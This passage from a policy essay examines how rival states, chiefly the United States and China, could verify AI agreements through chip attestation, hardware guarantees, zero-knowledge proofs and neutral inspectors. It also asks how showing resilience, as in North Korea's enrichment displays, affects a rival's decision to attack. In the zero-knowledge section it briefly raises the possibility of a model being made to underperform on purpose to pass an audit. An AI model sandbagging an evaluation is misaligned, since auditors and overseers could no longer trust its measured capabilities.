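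Simpler instruments would be quicker to install but prove less. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that a power meter alone puts only a loose limit on hidden computing. Public statements by AI companies prove even less. *Silent Updates* (2026) looked at nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally couldn't confirm that the model a company had tested was the one its customers were using.

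### Chips that report on themselves

Another approach uses the chip itself to verify facts. Hardware attestation uses a secret key in the chip to prove that the hardware is genuine and is running particular software (ARIA's *Scaling Trust*). Some of Nvidia's AI chips already offer a secure mode based on this idea. Two parties can use it to run an agreed test on a model without the tester seeing the weights or the developer seeing the questions. Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) discusses a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

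Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would go further by adding a second processor to each AI chip and sealing both in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The second processor could save samples of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the host had declared, or limit which other chips the AI chip could connect to. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they examined needed years of research.

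The governments would also have to trust whoever made the second processor. In *Part III* of a study of these guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each bloc build its own second processor and that the chip shut down if the two give different answers. Each bloc could also make one of two nested enclosures. In their example, the extra cost rises from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price, which they think would be bearable.

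Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. This would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one sabotaged device if a government had sabotaged 1,000, but only a 0.1 percent chance if it had sabotaged one. That is a serious weakness, because they say a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

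Cankaya would give up trying to build chips that both sides trust. He writes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Other researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a flaw by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, which leaves the visible layout unchanged. Cankaya's approach looks more promising for the next few years, since it needs no new chips. Hardware guarantees might suit a later agreement better, because they would stay with the chips wherever the host moved them.

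Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace much of this equipment. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) divides them into proofs that a particular model produced an answer, proofs that every step of a model's training followed the declared method, and proofs that the training or finished model has some property. Proving every training step is extremely slow. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), one system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single step for VGG-11, an old image-recognition model. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years.

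*zkLLMPoT* describes a way for a developer to prove only how well a finished model performs, without showing the auditor the weights or the training data. The auditor chooses the test data after the developer has committed to the model. This could help a state prove that a model was as weak as it claimed, provided the state couldn't make the model underperform on purpose, but it would not prove that the state had no stronger model.

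### How much a small leak can reveal

Some questions about an AI program require judgment rather than a simple calculation, such as whether a body of code is meant for designing weapons. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes letting an AI auditor read the code inside a secure chip and answer an inspector's questions. Limiting the number of questions keeps the leak to about 80 bits per session, equivalent to about 80 yes-or-no answers.

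At 80 bits per session, a competitor would need 100 billion sessions to copy a model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each. But 49 bits are enough to pick out any square meter on the Earth's surface. If the files gave the location of a hidden backup site, well-chosen questions could reveal it in one session. A limit that protects a program from theft may therefore do little to protect it from attack. The host would also need to restrict the topics of the questions and keep facts about buildings, power supply and staff out of the auditor's reach.

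### Choosing a neutral party

Even a machine that produces only a verdict needs people to install it, choose the samples and settle disputes. The next table compares four options for a check between two hostile governments, with ratings based on judgment.

| Neutral party | Competence | Independence | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | Low at first, since it would have to recruit scarce experts | Fairly high, though powerful members can put pressure on it | High, because its staff come from many countries and many governments want its reports |
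| Third state | Varies, and few states have experience with the largest data centers | Moderate, because it may depend on one rival for trade or defense | Moderate, because it has its own spies and the rivals may hack it |
| AI security institute | High for testing models, lower for searching buildings | Low, since it belongs to a government | Low if it belongs to the host, high if it belongs to the rival |
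| Joint secretariat of the two rivals | High if both lend good people | Neither rival controls it alone | High, unless the equipment limits what the rival's staff can see |

An impartial international agency can still leak information. UNSCOM worked for the Security Council, but American intelligence used its inspections of Iraq as cover for spying. An agency inspecting several leading AI programs at once would be especially tempting to infiltrate.

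National AI safety institutes already have useful experience working together. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (January 2026) describes a joint exercise with the institute's Korean counterpart. But those two governments are friendly. Beijing would have little reason to believe a clean report on an American company from an American or British institute, however skilled its testers.

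Past arms agreements are a mixed guide. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues find that the number of parties to an arms agreement best predicts what kind of inspection it uses. They also find that institutions played a disproportionately large role in inspections between adversaries, which they think suggests that an institution's credibility matters. For the near term, they recommend that governments oversee AI laboratories directly while preparing for a multilateral institution. ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run by former rivals Argentina and Brazil, is an encouraging example. A joint secretariat for AI could be safer for the host than ABACC if its staff saw only the verdict of each check, not the equipment being checked.

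For the United States and China, a joint secretariat looks like the best of the four options. The two governments wouldn't have to agree on an outsider to trust, and each would have its own experts present when a result was unclear. A smaller state that feared a much stronger rival might prefer an international agency, since the rival could dominate a body with only two members.

Whoever inspects should probably handle early disputes in private. The two sides in the 1987 missile treaty had a commission to handle compliance questions, but it couldn't resolve their accusations of cheating, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that a public accusation tends to become fixed policy. Privacy has a drawback here too, because a rival's legislature may suspect its own government of hiding a violation to save the agreement.

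### Daley's feedback argument

Daley, an AI researcher at Canada's Western University, doubts that better technology will solve these problems. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China announce large training runs in advance and a joint secretariat checks the records of chip use. Neither would have to slow down, and each would get some warning of what the other was doing. He assumes that both want such an agreement. That assumption may be false if one of them expects a lasting monopoly.

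Even then, he argues, three familiar difficulties would make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves its rival in doubt. The rival's politicians and officials, some of whom never wanted an agreement, cite that doubt to demand more access. That demand makes the inspected state more afraid of spying, which leads it to impose more restrictions.

The 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban show how doubts about verification are connected to demands for inspections. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. Opponents of a ban also argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how easily a country could hide a test this way depended on uncertain assumptions, and opponents chose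 the most alarming ones. With AI, a critic could likewise imagine a training run spread over hundreds of small sites or a new algorithm that needed far fewer chips.

AI also makes harmless-looking records more revealing. A log of when chips were in use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of repeated breakdowns might show that a country's computing is unreliable.

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is an inspection system that separates the answer about compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He says experts should test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. He cites experiments that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but adds that they don't show filtering would work across a whole agreement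 against a hostile government.

In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, when inspection helped an attacker a lot, every extra 10 percentage points of detection shifted the expected result of a war by 2 points in the rival's favor. The next table tests the idea by adding a filter that removes three fifths of the leak.

| Situation | Shift per 10 points of detection | Detection needed | Detection the host can safely allow | Result |
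|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2 | 72% | 45% | No deal |
| Filter | 0.8 | 61% | 97% | Deal |
| Filter, and politicians demand 90 percent detection | 0.8 | 90% | 97% | Deal |
| Filter, and the rival learns to get twice as much from the same data | 1.6 | 68% | 54% | No deal |

In this example, the filter breaks the cycle that Daley fears most, because each inspection reveals so much less that the host can accept even an extreme demand for certainty. Better analysis by the rival is more dangerous than such a demand, because it can undo the filter after the agreement has begun. Inspectors should therefore destroy whatever they don't need, or never collect it. Cankaya's hashes suit this rule well, since the underlying data stays in the building and better software can't extract anything from a hash. The timing and number of the hashes might still reveal something, so the host would want to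 release them in regular batches.

Filtering can't stop the rival from learning other facts through spies, satellites and company announcements, and those facts make a bare verdict more informative, as researchers studying warhead checks recognized. It also doesn't settle how much doubt a government should accept. For that, Daley proposes a panel of experts whom both sides trust, who would try to defeat the system and publish their conclusions but not their methods. He also wants joint trials before governments become committed to their negotiating positions. A scientific group spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the system for monitoring nuclear tests, and he admits that there isn't that much time for AI.

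If filtering did work, a refusal would be more damaging. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* argues that a government or company has no legitimate reason to refuse a check that reveals only whether its claim is true. This is the unraveling argument described earlier, applied to a case where honest disclosure does no harm. It holds only if the state being asked agrees that the check is safe. A government that suspected a flaw in the equipment would refuse even if its program were harmless, and its rival might mistake the refusal for a sign of guilt. A joint trial on an unimportant data center would let such a government look for flaws before anything important was at risk.

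Verification results also have to arrive in time. Daley points out that a check gives the rival no warning if it reveals a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model. A system that stores hashes and tests them months later could prove that a state complied last year, but a rival deciding whether to attack this month would need tests during training, which Daley thinks any agreement must include.

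## Showing that an attack would fail

A state can discourage an attack by releasing evidence that its program is spread out, backed up and quick to rebuild. This lowers s, the attack's chance of success in the rule used earlier. The rival may then hold back because an attack would achieve too little, even if it remains just as afraid of the program.

### The centrifuges at Yongbyon

On November 12, 2010, North Korean officials showed a new uranium enrichment plant at the Yongbyon nuclear complex to three visitors from Stanford University, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. On Hecker's six earlier trips to North Korea, officials had denied that the country enriched uranium.

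Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* reports that Hecker had expected to see a "couple of dozen" centrifuges. He saw more than a thousand from an observation deck, in two clean, modern halls. Hecker (2010) reports in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* that the chief process engineer put the total at 2,000, in six cascades, or connected groups. Officials said the plant was already making fuel with about 3.5 percent U-235 for a small power reactor, which was then little more than a foundation in a pit. Hecker calculated from the capacity they claimed that the plant could make up to two metric tons of this fuel a year or, if engineers reconnected the cascades, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for at least one bomb.

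The hosts showed as little as they could. The engineer began by saying that he and his colleagues had not wanted to show the plant, but that their superiors had told them to. They hurried the visitors along, and 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024) recalls that they did not allow photographs. Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running. When he warned that foreigners would worry about bombs, an official answered that anyone could tell from the control-room monitors that the plant was set up for reactor fuel, and that foreigners could think what they wanted.

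The finished plant suggested that North Korea had others. Hecker had inspected the same building in February 2008, when it held equipment for making fuel rods, and his hosts said that work on the enrichment plant had begun in April 2009. Iran had needed about 20 years to get cascades of this size running. North Korea could hardly have done it in 19 months unless its engineers had already built and tested centrifuges elsewhere. Foreign analysts had also failed to detect the plant, although it stood in the middle of a site they knew well. Hecker worried most that North Korea had another plant at a different site, at least as large and set up to make bomb material.

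That suspicion makes bombing Yongbyon less attractive. An attacker might have a 90 percent chance of destroying the plant it knows about. If it is sure there is no other plant, it also has a 90 percent chance of ending enrichment. That chance falls to 63 percent if the attacker sees a 30 percent chance of a hidden plant it can't find, and to 27 percent if it sees a 70 percent chance. North Korea could lower s this way without revealing a second plant or even claiming to have one. A state that wants an attack to look futile benefits from being suspected of hiding something, whereas South Africa had worked hard to remove that suspicion.

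### Why North Korea showed the plant

Deterrence only partly explains the visit. Hecker estimated that North Korea already had enough plutonium for four to eight simple bombs, and he did not think the new plant fundamentally changed the security calculations of the United States or its allies. The officials also presented the plant as civilian, which would be odd if they meant it as a threat.

There is better evidence that North Korea wanted to bargain. One official told the visitors that the country was willing to return to international talks on its nuclear program but could not wait for them to succeed. Another suggested starting from a joint statement that North Korea and the United States had issued in October 2000. Hecker (2010) noted in *Return trip to North Korea*, a set of slides for a Washington audience, that his hosts "had a specific message for each visit". But the display may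 have been less carefully planned than that suggests. Arms Control Today reports that North Korea apparently decided to show Hecker the plant after urging from Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy who had heard about the plant at Yongbyon earlier that month. Foreign Ministry officials were surprised that anyone had told him.

National pride was clearly involved. The hosts claimed to have made every component in North Korea, and they reminded Hecker that he was among those who had not believed their announcement in 2009. The reactor's target date was 2012, the centenary of the birth of the country's founder, Kim Il-sung. But a visit by three foreigners without cameras was poorly suited to impressing the North Korean public.

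Hecker took seriously North Korea's claim that the plant was for civilian power. The plant's capacity matched the needs of the reactor under construction, and converting the fuel-rod building had made it harder for North Korea to produce more plutonium. But North Korea had denied for years that it was enriching uranium, and it would have been easy to switch the plant to making bomb material. Inspectors or instruments at the site could easily have monitored which kind of uranium the plant made, though this would have revealed nothing about other sites.

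The evidence from 2010 best fits a mixture of two motives, bargaining and a real interest in nuclear power, with deterrence as a useful by-product. The visit did make pressure look futile to at least one expert, Hecker, who wrote that a military attack was "out of the question" and that tighter sanctions were a dead end, partly because the program had advanced so far. He recommended engagement.

### Later displays

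North Korea published its first pictures of centrifuges on September 13, 2024, when state media reported that Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, had visited an enrichment plant. The machines were more advanced than those Hecker had seen, according to 38 North's *First Look at North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024). State media did not name the place, but according to NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024), analysts matched the pictures to Kangson, a suspected covert site near Pyongyang. If the analysts were right, Hecker's worry about another plant was justified.

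Kim visited another new plant on June 3, 2026, again at an undisclosed location, according to the Associated Press's *North Korea unveils a new plant to produce fuel for nuclear weapons* (2026). Experts cited by the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026) thought the plant was a new building at Yongbyon. The newspaper interpreted the visit as an attempt to secure North Korea's status as a nuclear power shortly before a possible visit by China's president.

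In September 2026 the IAEA said that a new building at Yongbyon could hold up to 28 cascades and that an annex at Kangson had begun operating (Reuters, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026). If the cascades are the same size as those of 2010, 28 of them would contain about 9,300 centrifuges. Later that month satellite images showed another annex going up beside the original enrichment building, after Kim had ordered an "exponential" increase in the nuclear stockpile (Zwirko, *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon*, 2026).

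These displays fit deterrence much better than the 2010 visit did, because North Korea no longer pretends that the plants are civilian. They also give outsiders technical information. The IAEA based its findings partly on photographs from state media, and 38 North could judge the type of centrifuge from them. But North Korea has probably chosen carefully what to show, and the pictures mostly confirmed places that its enemies already suspected. Inquirer's *North Korea unveils its uranium enrichment facility* explains that it was unlikely to have revealed a hidden site through a visit by Kim, because outsiders watch his movements so closely.

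Nobody has attacked North Korea's plants, but this is weak evidence that the displays worked. North Korea can retaliate with nuclear weapons, so its enemies would risk very heavy losses (a high c) by attacking, even if they knew the location of every centrifuge. Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed its plants.

### When it pays to show a capability

Some military capabilities are useful only while they stay secret. A cyberattack, for example, may no longer work once the enemy learns about it, because the enemy can repair the flaw that made it possible. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more likely to reveal such a capability to influence a rival if they could replace it and the rival would struggle to counter it.

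| | The rival could counter it quickly | The rival would need a long time to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| **The state has nothing else like it** | Hide it | Depends on the case |
| **The state has other ways to do the same thing** | Depends on the case | Show it |

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) gives an example of each extreme. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a program in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command. The United States kept it secret because the Soviet Union could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed intercepted Soviet air defense communications to prove that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways to listen, and it expected the Soviet air defense forces to resist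 an expensive overhaul.

Green and Long's main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track the submarines but kept this secret because it thought the Soviet Union could soon fix the problem. After a spy ring in the US Navy gave the secret away, the Soviet Union built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines close to home, where it could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to find them. This time its admirals discussed this ability openly in Congress because they believed the Soviet Union could not easily build quieter submarines. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (International Security, 2021), Long quotes a former official who said in an interview that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain", meaning an American lead too large to overcome. Long thinks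 this worked fairly well, although he and Green also used the case to develop their theory.

Long argues that revealing a capability during a crisis often achieves little, because the rival can back down, fix the weakness and return two years later. In peacetime, revealing one can influence what the rival spends money on for years.

A state can sometimes show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were real while feeding it false technical details. Reviewing their theory in *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) concludes that states don't face a strict choice between concealing and revealing, and that the hard part is judging how much to reveal. Copying this deception would be dangerous for a state that also wants its rival to believe its reassurances, but such a state can keep details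 secret without lying about them.

### What an AI program could show

Green and Long study ways of attacking or watching a rival, but their two tests also apply to the ways an AI program could survive an attack. A single secret backup site fails both tests, because the program has no substitute for it and a rival that found it could destroy it. If the program had twenty sites, they would pass both, because it could do without several and the rival would have to find nearly all of them.

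| What would survive | What the state could say | What it should keep secret | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of model weights | How many complete copies it keeps apart | Locations, encryption keys, custodians | Corrupt many copies at once through shared software |
| Dispersed compute | The largest share of its chips at any one site | Which sites could take over from which | Strike the large sites, which are visible anyway |
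| Spare power | How long its main sites could run without the grid | Fuel deliveries, cables, transformers | Damage equipment that takes a long time to replace |
| Shared know-how | How many separate teams could restart the work | Names and home addresses | Kill or threaten researchers it has already identified |

Copying the weights is the cheapest form of protection. If an attacker has an 80 percent chance of destroying each copy, and the attempts are independent, it has a 33 percent chance of destroying all five copies and about a 1 percent chance of destroying all 20. But more copies also increase the risk of theft. If a thief has a 1 percent chance of stealing any given copy in a year, the chance of losing at least one of 20 is about 18 percent. The weights would also be of little use unless enough chips survived to run them or train a successor.

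Dispersed compute is harder to assess. In the next example, a program has ten equal sites, and an attacker has a 70 percent chance of destroying each.

| Sites the work needs | Sites the attacker must destroy | Chance of stopping the work |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | All ten | 3% |
| Any two | At least nine | 15% |
| Any three | At least eight | 38% |
| All ten | At least one | More than 99.9% |

Spreading compute across many sites protects work that a few sites can carry on alone, such as running a finished model. But it makes a training run that needs every site at once more vulnerable, because losing any one site stops the run, at least until engineers can restart it on fewer chips. A state that wanted to discourage an attack would therefore have to show both how widely it had spread its compute and how little of that compute it needed to continue.

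Such claims are cheap talk by themselves, and a drill would be more convincing. A neutral party could pick a site at random, watch the operators switch it off, and measure how long the other sites took to restore the work. It could report the time without revealing where the other sites were. A fragile program would fail, so the drill would be a costly signal in the sense used earlier. The drill would still be easier to survive than a real attack, which might hit several sites and the power grid at once.

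Showing how a program would recover from an attack can also teach a rival to protect its own. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate a related risk in Green and Long's theory, that technology will spread. The spread of resilience may be an advantage, because if both programs can survive an attack, neither government has much to gain by striking first.

### AGI Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium

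Two RAND proposals from 2026 rely on resilience. In April Frelinger and Mueller published the AGI Rideout strategy, named after the idea in nuclear planning of absorbing an attack and still being able to respond. It was inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes and to keep American leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

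The two parts of the strategy affect different governments' decisions. A resilient American industry gives China less reason to attack, because it lowers s. Defenses against Chinese AI-enabled weapons give the United States less reason to attack China, because they lower L, the loss it fears from falling behind. However, China might worry about those defenses if they also weakened its ability to retaliate.

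Mazarr had proposed a similar strategy in February, called Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

- promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress, with transparency about American policy
- better intelligence about AI programs and the dangers they create
- enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind
- resilience, both in the AI industry and across society

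Resilience is the most important of these. Mazarr would hide and disperse parts of the AI industry, harden and actively defend them, and add spare capacity. He would also prepare the rest of society for AI-assisted attacks by criminals and terrorists, which he considers a more likely danger than sudden domination by one country. He expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and to advance unevenly across fields, so in his view no single moment would force a government to choose between attacking and surrendering.

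Mazarr compares this to the Cold War, when neither superpower could prevent the other from striking back. But a data center that survives an attack can only keep running and can't punish the attacker as a missile could, so he wants the United States to keep a wide range of other ways to retaliate. The comparison also holds only if a rival can tolerate the surviving program. Each superpower could tolerate the other's missiles because it had its own, but a rival that expected the AI program to make its missiles useless would lack that reassurance.

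Hiding parts of the industry also seems to conflict with Mazarr's call for transparency. The government could do both by publishing an outline of what would survive an attack and keeping the locations secret, but his essay does not make this distinction.

### Protection against reassurance

The main objection to both strategies is that protection conflicts with reassurance, as Mueller described in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. A program that nobody can stop is safe from attack, but it leaves fearful rivals without a last resort.

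Some proposals favor vulnerability for that reason, including the theory of MAIM (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further and describes a world that deliberately enters "mutually assured compute destruction". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state's pursuit of total dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war. A government that agreed might see backup sites as part of that pursuit.

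Mueller doubts that the conflict is equally sharp everywhere. Many kinds of resilience pose little or no threat to others, since a spare transformer or a backup copy does not help anyone attack. He thinks being able to trace a covert attack to its source is a pure gain. He also thinks deliberate vulnerability would be hard to arrange in the United States, where the industry is very large, has a lot of spare capacity and belongs to many private companies. Those companies might also resist paying for more protection than they think they need.

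The next table shows how protection can either prevent an attack or provoke a larger one. The feared loss is again 100. The rival would lose 12 by attempting sabotage and 30 by launching missile strikes. Protecting the program lowers the chance of success from 50 to 20 percent for sabotage and from 60 to 50 percent for missile strikes.

| Rival's estimate of the threat | Program | Net gain from sabotage | Net gain from missile strikes | Rival's choice |
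|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Exposed | 8 | −6 | Sabotage |
| 40% | Protected | −4 | −10 | No attack |
| 90% | Exposed | 33 | 24 | Sabotage |
| 90% | Protected | 6 | 15 | Missile strikes |

In this example, protection prevents the attack if the rival is moderately afraid, but makes it switch from sabotage to missiles if it thinks the program is more than 60 percent likely to become a grave threat. If the protection itself raised the rival's estimate from 40 to 90 percent, the rival would launch a bombing campaign when it would otherwise probably have tried sabotage.

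That danger is greatest for states without nuclear weapons, which can't count on the risk of nuclear war to deter missile strikes. Strikes on American or Chinese data centers would carry that risk, so their cost would be far above 30, and protecting the data centers against sabotage would leave the rival with few acceptable options.

Incomplete protection may be worse than none. If it raises the rival's estimate of the threat from 30 to 40 percent but lowers an attack's chance of success only from 50 to 40 percent, the rival's expected benefit from attacking, the product of the two, rises from 15 to 16 percent. Mueller recommends that the United States have experts plan mock attacks on its own AI industry, because the most important weaknesses may not be the obvious ones.

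Announcing protection too early is also risky. Suppose a rival sees a 30 percent chance of a grave threat and will know for certain within a year. Attacking now would have a 50 percent chance of success and a net value of 15 − 12 = 3. Waiting would be worth more, 0.3 × (50 − 12) = 11.4, because the rival would attack only if the threat proved real. But if the rival learns that new defenses will cut an attack's chance of success to 10 percent by then, a later attack would not be worthwhile even against a real threat. Waiting would then be worth nothing, so the rival would do better to attack now. A state should therefore finish its backups before describing them. North Korea followed that order in 2010. By its own account, it completed the enrichment plant only a few days before Hecker arrived.

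The deterrent effect should outweigh the provocative one if the protection is already in place and covers nearly everything the program needs, and if the rival expects AI to change the balance of power slowly. As of late 2026, Washington and Beijing broadly seem to expect such a slow change. The provocative effect should be stronger if the rival expects the program to put it at the state's mercy soon, especially if the state is still building its defenses.

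A state in that more dangerous position could back up the models its economy already depends on, while leaving its most advanced training runs at a few large sites that a rival can see and could still disrupt. Its hospitals and banks would then keep running after an attack, but the attack might stop its attempt to build a much stronger model. The rival would have to believe that no copy of the newest weights was stored elsewhere, which the state would find very hard to prove.
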